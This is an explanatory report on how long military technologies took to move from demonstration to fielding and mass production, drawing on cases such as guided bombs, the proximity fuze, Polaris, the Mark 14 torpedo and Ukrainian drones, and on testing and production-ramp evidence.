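Stern blames part of the delay on the satellites. The Air Force had planned to launch them on the space shuttle, and the loss of the *Challenger* in 1986 (he gives the year as 1988) set the system back by years. The full set was not in orbit until 1995. The setback probably slowed satellite guidance in general, but it can't explain all of JDAM's delay, because the bomb entered service three years after the satellites were complete. Both services had also tested a simpler kit in the late 1980s that used only motion sensors, without satellites. Its planned accuracy was about 30 metres, and neither service bought it.

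### When did most American bombs become guided?

The guided weapon totals in this table come from Watts's briefing *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (2006). They include missiles that aircraft and ships fired at ground targets.

| Campaign | Guided weapons used by US forces | Guided share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 17,162 | About 8% | Guided bombs and missiles, against about 210,000 unguided bombs |
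| Kosovo, 1999 | 6,708 | About 35% | Bombs only |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 12,001 | About 56% | Bombs only, up to early February 2002 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 17,799 | About 66% | Guided bombs and missiles, against 9,251 unguided bombs |

Published estimates of guided bombs' share in 1991 range from 4 to 10 per cent. The lowest, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts only laser-guided bombs. The 8 per cent in the table is calculated from a guided total based on the Gulf War Air Power Survey and the number of unguided bombs given in *Warplanes* (2003), from the military news site StrategyPage.

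The 1999 figure is the most disputed. Stern says the Yugoslavia campaign was the first to use more precision weapons than unguided ones, which conflicts with the usual figure of 35 per cent precision weapons. He may be including the smaller campaign over Bosnia in 1995, for which StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2003) gives 60 per cent.

Estimates for Afghanistan range from about 50 to 75 per cent. The 56 per cent figure, like the 35 per cent for Kosovo, comes from StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002), and is the most useful estimate because it is accompanied by the number of bombs. The Iraq figure is firmer. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 68 per cent, but that includes allied weapons and missiles fired from helicopters. Counting only laser-guided bombs and JDAMs against unguided bombs gives about 62 per cent, so guided weapons were the majority on any of these counts.

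By 2003 the United States also had a battle network that could find moving targets in bad weather. When a three-day sandstorm hit Iraq that March, Iraqi commanders apparently expected it to hide their tanks from aircraft. American radar aircraft tracked the vehicles through the storm, and strike aircraft destroyed many of them with JDAMs. Laser-guided bombs would have been nearly useless in those conditions, and so would JDAMs without target coordinates.

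Stern thinks the need for precision also grew, because fighters in Yugoslavia often operated near civilians, while Iraq's forces in 1991 had obvious military sites. He also argues that cheap, accurate bombs made American leaders more willing to use force. He thinks the bombs may have caused more civilian suffering than they prevented, though he admits this is hard to prove.

### How much of the delay could the Air Force have avoided?

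Immature technology explains most of the 25 years between Fritz X and the first combat tests of Paveway. More money might have produced better radio-guided bombs, but nobody could have built a laser-guided bomb before the first working laser in 1960. Laser-guided bombs were being tested in combat eight years later.

The 18-year delay from 1973 to 1991 was mostly a choice. The Air Force had a bomb that worked in clear air, evidence from more than 10,000 combat drops, and advice to buy more. It did not have enough designators and aircraft to carry them, but it could have bought those sooner.

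This choice probably delayed fielding at scale by only about ten years, though, because the United States fought no large air campaign between 1973 and 1991. Even if the Air Force had embraced the bombs at once, the Gulf War would have been its first chance to use them in a majority of attacks in a major war. Iraq's desert suited laser guidance better than Europe did, despite some bad weather, so with enough bombs and designators the Air Force might have reached that majority in 1991 instead of 2001.

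The last ten years were a mixture of the two. JDAM took about seven years from the start of the joint programme to entry into service, and then had to be fitted to more aircraft. But the aerospace company Northrop had begun work on the simpler all-weather kit in about 1981. If the services had backed it then and moved at JDAM's pace, they could have had it by about 1989. A bomb that landed 30 metres from its target would have been little use against a bridge or a concrete shelter, but it would have worked through cloud against larger targets.

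Faster research could have shortened the search for a practical guidance system and perhaps produced satellite guidance sooner. It would have done much less to speed adoption after 1973, when the Air Force already had a guided bomb that had brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge but still planned to rely on unguided ones.

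## Are these four cases typical?

These four cases are probably not typical. All four weapons are famous successes, and a world war, or the fear of one, sped up three of them. Weapons that reused existing parts have reached combat in two or three years, while many ambitious projects never reached the field. The most expensive current American programmes take about 11 years just to get from their formal start to a first usable unit.

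### The four cases side by side

| Technology | Demonstration | First operational use | Fielding at scale | Demonstration to first use | First use to scale | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine (Germany, Britain) | 1937 | July 1944 | Summer to October 1944 | About 7 years | 3 months or less | Making a turbine that lasted |
| Radar (Britain) | February 1935 | Spring 1937 | September 1939 | About 2 years | About 2.5 years | Building stations and learning to use their reports |
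| Atomic bomb (United States) | December 1938 | August 1945 | 1949–51 | 6.7 years | 4 to 6 years | Making uranium and plutonium, then low urgency |
| Guided bombs (Germany, then United States) | By 1943 | 1943 | October 2001 | Not counted | 58 years | Crude guidance until 1968, then the Air Force's reluctance |

The totals range from about four and a half years to 58, and their average of roughly 20 years is not close to any of them. The delays also came at different stages. Almost all of the jet engine's delay came before its first mission, while all of the guided bomb's came after its first mission. The guided bomb's total is still 33 years if the count starts at the first combat tests of the laser-guided version, in 1968.

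### What the sample leaves out

The most serious omission is weapons that never reached the field. They drop out of the average because they have no lead time, which makes the estimate too short. Suppose engineers demonstrate ten new weapons. Four reach the field after 5, 7, 11 and 58 years, and six never do. The median for those four is 9 years, but only three of the ten weapons are in service after 11 years.

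Failures are easy to find. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes the US Navy's rail gun, which used magnetic force instead of explosives to fire projectiles. In tests, it fired them at more than five times the speed of sound, but its barrel wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough electricity. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending 15 years and about $500 million on it.

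Another example is the Airborne Laser, a modified Boeing 747 meant to shoot down ballistic missiles just after launch. Sheila Widnall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, thought it might rank with the atomic bomb and the jet engine. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, objected that a fleet of these aircraft would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. The Pentagon put it into storage in 2011. Someone who picked four promising weapons in advance, instead of four famous ones afterwards, might well have included it.

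Failures are still common. GAO lists three major programmes that, by early 2026, the Pentagon had cancelled, cut short or was considering cancelling: an armoured vehicle, a frigate and the control system for new GPS satellites. They had been in development for more than seven, five and 13 years respectively. A companion report, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), finds that the costliest programmes since 1990 have often failed to deliver anything usable.

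War shortened some of these lead times, so the estimate is also too short, at least for a country at peace. Radar is a partial exception, because Britain built its network before the fighting began, though it was rearming against Germany. Peace lengthened the guided bomb's lead time, because the Air Force had no large campaign to use it in for 18 years. The wartime cases may still be a fair guide for a country already at war or in an arms race.

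The estimate is probably too long because the four cases are famous. Historians write more about inventions that needed new industries or new kinds of organisation, and these take longer to reach the field than a better part for an existing weapon.

### Weapons that arrived faster

| Weapon | Work begins | First combat use or patrol | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity fuze | August 1940 | January 1943 | 2 years 5 months |
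| P-51 fighter, original engine | May 1940 | May 1942 | 2 years |
| P-51 fighter, Merlin engine | August 1942 | December 1943 | 1 year 4 months |
| Polaris missile | 1955 | November 1960 | About 5 years |
| Small attack drones in Ukraine | 2022 | 2022 | Months |

These times are measured from the start of work rather than from a demonstration, so the gap between these weapons and the four main cases is even larger than it appears.

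The proximity fuze was a tiny radio in the nose of a shell. It sent out radio waves and set off the explosive when the reflection from an aircraft became strong enough, at about 70 feet. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT FUZE*, a history from the laboratory that developed it, dates the first successful firing of a complete fuze to September 1941. The Navy signed a production contract four months later, and the fuze shot down its first aircraft only 16 months after that first firing.

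The hardest part was making vacuum tubes that could survive being fired from a gun. The project assigned five companies to the problem. One never got beyond laboratory quantities, and another made two million tubes that the project had to set aside because of their poor quality. A third eventually made 260,000 a day. If the project had relied on a single company, it could easily have chosen the wrong one.

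The Navy also took a financial risk. According to NAVSEA, the command that buys the US Navy's ships and weapons, Vice Admiral Hussey authorised the first $85 million of production contracts on his own responsibility. Carnegie Science, whose scientists began the work, says the fuze was ready for anti-aircraft trials in August 1942. On the first day, the fuzes destroyed all three target drones allotted to the trials. Factories had made about 1.3 million fuzes by the end of 1943 and 22 million by August 1945. Gunners needed some instruction but no new guns or tactics. The Allies held the fuze back from the Atlantic and Mediterranean for about six months, partly because they expected the Germans to be better than the Japanese at jamming it.

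The P-51 Mustang is a famous example of fast design. Engineers at North American Aviation started drawing it on 5 May 1940 and finished the prototype's airframe on 9 September. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the time as 117 days, although those dates are 127 days apart. The airframe was finished a little over 100 days after Britain's firm order in late May.

The airframe was ready before its engine, which arrived late and did not match the drawings. The aircraft first flew on 26 October. Its American engine lost power at high altitude, so the RAF used the aircraft mainly for reconnaissance and ground attack, and the US Army's buyers showed little interest. In August 1942 work began in England on fitting a Rolls-Royce Merlin, an engine already in service in the Spitfire. The Merlin-powered version flew that October. According to the 163d Attack Wing, a unit of the US Air National Guard,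 Merlin-powered Mustangs entered combat over Europe in December 1943.

By then, 43 months had passed since the first drawings, and the airframe had taken only about four of them. Even if the designers had finished it in a day, the Mustang would have started escorting bombers to Germany at most four months sooner.

Polaris, the first American missile launched from a submerged submarine, shows that peacetime programmes can be fast too. The Navy set up an office in 1955 to put an Army missile on a ship, then decided to build its own solid-fuel missile instead. To save time, it adapted an attack submarine by cutting the hull in half and inserting a missile section (Hernandez, 2026, *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years*). Time reported in 1960 that the programme's head, Admiral William Raborn, "poured new money into every bottleneck". By then Congress had appropriated $2.7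 billion.

The submarine *George Washington* began its first patrol with 16 missiles on 15 November 1960. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* says this was five years ahead of the original schedule, while *Time* had put the lead at three years. The job took the Navy five years, so planners had expected it to take eight to ten. The Navy first fired a Polaris with a live nuclear warhead in May 1962, 18 months after the first patrol.

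Ukraine's small attack drones reached combat even faster. Soldiers and volunteers began arming commercial drones in 2022. Many later ones were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target through a video link. In July 2026, President Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year, ten times his original pledge (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

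The output figures conflict. Korshak (2026), in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*, had given only four million a year the month before. But RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reports an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone for 2026, which makes the higher total more plausible. By any of these figures, the drones are in the field at scale. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, credits drones with more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Fedorov championed the drone programme, so his figure may be too high.

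The drones' lead time looks short partly because the count starts in 2022. Hobbyists had been racing similar aircraft for years, and consumer electronics firms had already made the motors, cameras and batteries cheap.

### What did the fast weapons have in common?

All four weapons relied heavily on existing technology and manufacturing. The fuze fitted the Navy's standard five-inch shells, and companies such as Eastman Kodak and Hoover made parts for it. The Merlin was already in mass production, Polaris used an existing submarine design, and the drones used commercial parts. Each weapon also needed something new. The fuze needed tougher tubes, for example, and Polaris needed a new kind of missile. But their engineers had far fewer unsolved problems than the people who built the first jets.

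Demand was urgent too, though not at first for the Mustang. The US Army began ordering the Merlin version in August 1942, but its requests became urgent only in July 1943, when it asked for as much range as possible. On 17 August 1943 it lost 60 bombers on raids beyond the reach of their escorts.

People were also willing to accept failures. The fuze project had several tube makers, so it could continue when some were unsuccessful, and a drone that misses is cheap to replace. Failure is harder to accept with an aircraft carrier, because building five competing designs at once would be too expensive.

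### How long do weapons take in peacetime?

GAO's 2026 assessment has the newest figures for large American programmes. Those that had reached initial operational capability took 11 years on average, and those that had not yet reached it were expected to take more than 12. These averages are measured from a programme's formal launch, not from the invention, so the time from demonstration to fielding at scale would usually be longer.

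The wartime cases look much faster when measured in roughly the same way. The Manhattan Project took 38 months from its official start to Hiroshima. Britain had its first five radar stations working 32 months after the Treasury approved them.

The 12-year figure is probably too low. It leaves out six programmes, most of them long delayed, that have not yet set new delivery dates. Eight others have postponed tests or production decisions without moving their final date, and GAO doubts they will meet it. But GAO studies only the Pentagon's most expensive weapons, including aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, so smaller weapons may well take less time.

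GAO attributes many of the delays to programmes starting with technology that isn't ready. The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. By contrast, the Army took seven years to identify which technologies its XM30 infantry vehicle depended on, and then found that several were immature.

### Why do planners expect weapons sooner?

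Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, argues that American planners are usually too optimistic about new weapons in the short run. One reason is the planning fallacy, the habit of planning for the best case and ignoring how long similar projects took. Another is that people accept evidence they like if they can believe it, but accept evidence they dislike only if they have to.

Programme managers also have a practical reason to sound hopeful, because their programmes compete for money and a frank account of the problems could get one cancelled. Outsiders cannot tell whether a manager is exaggerating on purpose or believes the forecast, but the effect on the schedule is the same either way.

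*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* also blames military culture, including a "can-do" attitude that makes doubts look like defeatism. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved" for the Nike-X missile-defence system. The United States opened one site of a successor system in 1975 and closed it within months. Lin thinks Americans are prone to this confidence because they learned that radar and the atomic bomb won the Second World War. Radar and the bomb are two of the four main cases here, so anyone who judges new weapons by them risks the same overconfidence.

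Lin chose examples that had attracted extravagant claims and did not count how often forecasts came true. The article is therefore good evidence that over-optimism happens, but it cannot be used to estimate how many years to add to a typical schedule. Lin also accepts that people tend to underestimate new technology in the long run. In 1977 GAO criticised the plan for GPS because the military had not formally established a need for it, but nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft now depends on it.

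Lin thinks AI may partly escape this pattern because developers can change software without rebuilding a factory. But military certification, secrecy and testing still slow it down, and early systems have failed badly outside the conditions they were trained for. One experimental program learned to recognise missiles from images of a single missile seen at an angle. When it looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers.

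### Technical necessity or lack of urgency?

Both caused delays, in proportions that varied by weapon. Polaris shows that urgency can speed up development even without a war, since money and priority cut three to five years from its schedule. Urgent wartime need had already produced the homing torpedo in 17 months.

Urgency could not make up for missing technology, however. Germany was desperate for jets but still needed seven years. In the 1980s the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from Soviet missiles, had President Reagan's support and tens of billions of dollars, but it never deployed a weapon.

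Priorities and organisation therefore probably explain most of the difference between Polaris's five years and the 11 that GAO finds today, although modern weapons are also more complex. The jet engine took seven years and the fuze two and a half, mostly for engineering reasons.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) takes a similar view of military AI and describes the American problem as institutional, not technological. Ukraine can move commercial technology into combat within weeks because charities raise money for specific needs, engineers work close to the front, and officials tolerate risks they would not accept in peacetime. Ruzic thinks other countries could copy some of these methods, such as placing engineers with military units, but could not match Ukraine's overall speed without a comparable war.

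Peacetime programmes also spend some of their time making weapons more reliable. Germany got its jets into service by accepting engines that lasted 25 hours. An air force that expects its pilots and aircraft to survive for years would not want to accept such engines.

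## How much time does testing take, and can simulation replace it?

Testing a new weapon usually takes months or years, and simulation can replace only part of it. Computer models work best when engineers already have good measurements of the conditions a weapon will meet. They are least reliable for new materials, extreme speeds and enemies who change their tactics, so the most novel weapons will probably still need the most physical testing. Skipping tests can put a weapon into service sooner. But the United States sent the Mark 14 torpedo and the Sparrow missile to war with too little realistic testing, and both failed in combat for years.

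### Three kinds of test

| Kind of test | What it finds out | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | How a material, a flame or a structure behaves | Some effects appear only after long running, or in materials that nobody has made yet |
| Developmental | Whether the weapon meets its specification | Test ranges and test weapons are scarce, and each repair needs another test |
| Operational | Whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic combat conditions | It needs nearly finished weapons, trained crews and people to play the enemy |

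Discovery tests found the vibration that broke the Jumo 004's blades and the impurity that ruled out the plutonium gun in 1944. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, says in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational tests matter because a weapon can meet its specification and still be of little use in combat.

Endurance testing is the simplest reason for delay. An engine that should last 1,000 hours has to run nonstop for about six weeks before anyone can be sure that it does. Running ten engines at once gives more results but doesn't shorten the six weeks. Engineers can run an engine hotter to wear it out faster, but they then need to know how heat affects wear, which takes more tests.

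Proving that a weapon is reliable also takes many firings. Suppose a navy wants to be 90 per cent confident that a missile works at least nine times in ten. It needs 22 successes in a row, because a missile that worked exactly nine times in ten would pass that test about 10 per cent of the time (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). At two firings a month, the trials take 11 months. If a missile fails and engineers change the design, the earlier successes are weaker evidence that the new design is reliable.

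Faults can also hide one another. Suppose a weapon has five faults, and each one appears only after engineers have repaired the one before. If each round takes a month of testing and two months of diagnosis and repair, the work takes 15 months. If AI cut diagnosis and repair to a week per round, the work would take just over six months, five of them spent on testing.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three serious faults. It ran about 10 feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, often fired too early or not at all. Its contact exploder, meant for direct hits, often failed when the torpedo struck a ship squarely.

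Each fault made the others harder to see. When a torpedo passed under a ship without exploding, the crew couldn't tell whether it had run too deep or the magnetic exploder had failed. Through a periscope, a premature explosion could look like a hit. While torpedoes were running under their targets, few struck a hull, so the contact exploder was rarely tested.

The Navy needed about 22 months of war to find and fix all three torpedo faults. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia, and the holes showed how deep the torpedoes ran. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for torpedoes, accepted the result in August. After the Navy corrected the depth, many torpedoes still exploded early, and in June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder. A month later the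 submarine *Tinosa* fired one torpedo after another squarely into the side of a stationary Japanese ship, but they failed to explode.

Lockwood's staff then had torpedoes fired at a cliff in Hawaii and dummy warheads dropped from a crane onto steel plates. They found that a square hit jammed the firing pin before it could set off the warhead. A lighter pin solved the problem that autumn.

These tests took days or weeks. Most of the 22 months went to patrols that gave ambiguous evidence and to arguments with the bureau, which tended to blame the crews. Before the war, the Navy had been reluctant to destroy torpedoes, which cost about $10,000 each. It had tried the magnetic exploder on a real hull only in 1926, when one of two shots failed. A few dozen live shots in the 1930s would probably have revealed all three faults.

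The depth error also shows how a simulation can go wrong. The instrument that recorded a torpedo's depth in trials had the same flaw as the torpedo's own depth gauge, so their readings matched. A computer model that relied on the same pressure readings would have given the same wrong depth.

### The Sparrow missile

The AIM-7 Sparrow was a radar-guided missile that American fighters carried over Vietnam. According to figures from Watts, it performed much better in the Gulf War.

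| Period | Attempted shots | Aircraft shot down | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1965–68 | 331 | 26 | 7.9% |
| Vietnam, 1971–73 | 281 | 30 | 10.7% |
| Gulf War, 1991, all reported shots | 88 | 26 | 29.5% |
| Gulf War, 1991, only engagements that brought down an aircraft | 42 | 26 | 61.9% |

Poor electronics were a large part of the problem in Vietnam. About two thirds of the Sparrows that American crews fired between 1971 and 1973 malfunctioned. But when the Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to investigate in 1968, he found many faults that realistic trials could have exposed earlier. Nobody had verified the ranges at which the missile could hit a fighter in a hard turn, and the shortest and longest of those ranges could be as little as 500 feet apart. Ground crews handled the missiles like ordinary bombs and often dented them, and some aircrews had never fired a missile before doing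 so in combat. The F-4 fighter's radar was designed to find bombers at high altitude and was poor at picking out small fighters flying close to the ground.

Better testing could have led to new tactics, training and handling before the war, but not to the solid-state electronics that made later Sparrows reliable. Watts counts at least four models between the marginal early version and the one that worked in 1991. He also cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who argues that a weapon needs three or four generations of hardware, and practice with each, to reach its full potential.

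How much the missile had improved by 1991 depends on which success rate is right. The 61.9 per cent figure leaves out engagements in which every missile missed, so it is probably too high. The 29.5 per cent figure is probably too low, because it comes from supply records that may include missiles damaged on the ground. Daily reports that should cover every Sparrow fired by American F-15Cs show that they used 43 on combat sorties and shot down 24 aircraft with them, a rate of about 56 per cent. Watts's preference for the higher figure therefore seems reasonable. Some of the gain came from better-trained pilots and from the crews of radar aircraft, who told them which targets were hostile.

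### What can simulation replace?

Simulation has replaced many physical tests in aircraft design. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner but only 11 for the 787, about 25 years later, because computers could calculate airflow well enough to reject weak designs early. The 787 still needed 20 months of flight tests before regulators certified it. In 2013, little more than a year after it entered service, overheating batteries grounded the whole fleet.

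Nuclear weapons are an even stronger case for simulation. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its laboratories kept certifying warheads with the help of supercomputers. They could do this because they had data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, continued to run laboratory experiments, and were mostly certifying designs that had already been tested in explosions. A country without such data, or one that wanted a radically different warhead, could trust its models much less.

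Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, show how models can fail when there is too little test data behind them. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, flew an experimental glider called HTV-2 at about 20 times the speed of sound in 2010 and lost it after nine minutes. Engineers corrected the stability problem behind the loss, and it did not return on the second flight, in 2011. But much more of the glider's skin peeled away than they had expected, and DARPA lost that glider too. The agency concluded that thermal models and ground tests could not predict conditions at that speed. Wind tunnels can reproduce those conditions only in part, and often for just a few thousandths of a second.

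More recent programmes have had simpler problems too. The US Army planned to field its Dark Eagle hypersonic missile in 2023 but called off test launches that March and September after problems in pre-launch checks. Better models of hot gas would not have helped with those problems. The complete missile first flew successfully in June 2024. Each launch also needs a long stretch of empty ocean and ships or aircraft to record the flight, so cancelling a test can cause months of delay.

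Software can improve much faster. In 2022 and 2023, American engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 test flights of a modified F-16 that AI could fly. Between flights, an AI pilot can practise thousands of fights in simulation. Engineers then use physical trials to check whether the real aircraft, sensors and weapons behave as they did in simulation.

The US Air Force is testing its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fight alongside crewed fighters, in stages. General Atomics' version recently fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, following a similar test of Anduril's version in July (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). Another trial was due in December. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be key to getting operators to trust the drones (Stassis,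 *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, 2026).

An enemy is harder to simulate than an aircraft, because an enemy adapts. GPS-guided artillery shells were very accurate when Ukraine first used them, then missed most of their targets once Russian units learned to jam the signals. AI could play the enemy and try far more countermeasures than human testers would think of, but it couldn't determine which ones a real enemy could build, or how well they would work against equipment it had no measurements of.

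### Evidence from civilian science

Civilian research offers some evidence that when AI speeds up scientists' work, more hypotheses wait to be tested. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines three sources: about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

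Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 per cent of people who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its results. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated research systems, said laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

The survey is weak evidence about weapons. Its participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they reported their own experience. They were not asked how long a weapon takes to test. A bigger backlog of untested ideas doesn't show that testing has slowed, because scientists could be testing more ideas than before but thinking of new ones even faster. A weapons programme needs one design that works, so it can ignore most of its backlog if AI is good at picking the best ideas.

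But the survey fits a wider pattern. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI will speed up a field most where computers can check the results, as they can for mathematical proofs. Computers can check some weapons work, including software and some electronics, but a new explosive or engine still needs a physical test.

### Does less testing save time?

The Pentagon has cut back the office that checks its operational tests, partly to get weapons to troops faster. Congress created this office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The armed services run most tests themselves. The office approves their plans and gives Congress an independent view of the results.

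Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office in May 2025. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he argued that redundant functions in the office were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

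GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked expertise in the weapons they oversaw. Some staff told the auditors that the services might use the fast acquisition track to avoid certain tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter gives the original number of posts as 126 and doesn't mention the partial recovery to 45.

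The office's annual reports also disappeared from its public website in the summer of 2026. The Pentagon called this a security measure, and POGO has republished the reports.

It is too early to tell whether the cuts have put faulty weapons into the field. GAO's warning rests largely on interviews with the office's staff, who have an interest in its survival but also know its work best. Former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

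The time saved is just as uncertain. The savings promised in the memo were more than $300 million a year, but according to the letter, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the decision by May 2026. Having fewer people review tests doesn't shorten the tests, so it gets a weapon to the field sooner only if the review was holding up the schedule.

The Pentagon could probably save more time by testing differently. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers early, testing in repeated small rounds, collecting users' feedback throughout and using digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep updating with data from the real weapon. The Pentagon's policies for its main acquisition tracks largely lacked these practices. According to the letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

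Testing less makes most sense for cheap weapons that go straight into a war. A Ukrainian drone pilot can report a fault the same day, and the workshop can change the next batch. It makes much less sense for a hypersonic missile that may sit in storage for years, because its faults may not be discovered until a war begins.

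## How fast can weapons production grow?

Weapons output can double or triple every year once factories, parts and trained workers are in place, but getting them can take two years or more. In the Second World War, American fighter production almost tripled each year. American output of artillery shells and Patriot air-defence missiles has recently grown by only about a quarter a year, even though the government urgently wanted more of both.

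### The steps of a production ramp

| Step | Work | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Construct a building or convert an old one | Contracts, permits and construction |
| Machine tools | Install machines and adjust them until the parts meet the specification | A new process that doesn't work |
| Materials and components | Suppliers raise their own output | Only one approved supplier |
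| Workers | Recruit and train people | Skilled trades that take years to learn |
| Learning | Workers and engineers find faster methods | Changes to the design |

The scarcest input sets the output. A factory that could assemble 500 missiles a month makes only 50 if it receives 50 rocket motors.

Even a missile already in production takes years to arrive after a government pays for it. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, Park's analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a timetable for the American JASSM cruise missile. The Pentagon needs about six months to sign a contract, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the last of that year's order arrives 11 months after that. The total is 53 months, though some of that may be spent waiting behind earlier orders.

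### The learning curve

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright described how aircraft became cheaper to build with practice. Each time the total number built doubles, the labour needed for the next one falls by roughly the same percentage. As a formula:

hours for unit *n* = hours for the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

The number *b* measures how fast the factory learns. If each doubling cuts the hours by 20 per cent, *b* is about 0.32.

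Suppose the first missile takes 1,000 hours of work. The second then takes 800, the fourth 640 and the hundredth about 227. At that point, a factory with 100 workers who each work 160 hours a month can make about 70 missiles a month. By the thousandth missile, each one takes 108 hours and the same workers can make almost 150 a month.

Those 900 missiles take about eight months to build. Doubling output again with the same workforce would take almost three years, because the factory would have to build more than 7,000 missiles first. Learning therefore helps most at the beginning, and fast growth after that needs more people and machines. A redesign can undo some of the learning, a risk Junkers took each time it altered the Jumo 004.

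### How fast did output grow in past emergencies?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how quickly the world could make robots if they suddenly became far more useful. It covers humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones. It first examines how fast production grew after sudden jumps in demand, then how long it takes to build factories and which components would run out.

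The table gives their growth figures as yearly multipliers, so 2 means output doubles each year. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | Acceleration | Doubling time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times | 6 months |
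| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. This range fits the fighters, tanks and shells. Synthetic rubber is far above it because the industry started from almost nothing, and building it still took four years. Drones are below the range, although the study names them as an example of a demand shock.

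The forecast is much lower if it uses the acceleration actually seen in drones. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, and output was doubling every 33 months. If a shock came at the end of 2027, output by the end of 2030 would be about 150 to 600 million drones a year under the headline range, but about 95 million under the drone figure. However, the worldwide figure includes much faster growth in Ukraine, where small workshops began with almost no output in 2022.

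Six cases are too few to give a firm range. The wartime cases also had unusual help, because governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, which they rarely do in peacetime. But robots that could do most manual work might attract more money than any of these products did.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They don't model superhuman AI in charge of it, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots. Their figures are therefore a baseline for AI-driven production, which could grow faster if AI removes some of the usual delays.

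### Factories and components

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Using this and other cases, Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual there. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Installing the machines and getting the process to work affect the timeline more than putting up the building.

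Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. Most of the factory jobs wouldn't require advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction.

Robot production could grow for a long time before most components limited it. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. The main exception is precision reducers, sets of gears that convert a motor's fast rotation into slower rotation with more force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Present output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025, or about 750,000 four-legged robots, but only if no other industry got any reducers.

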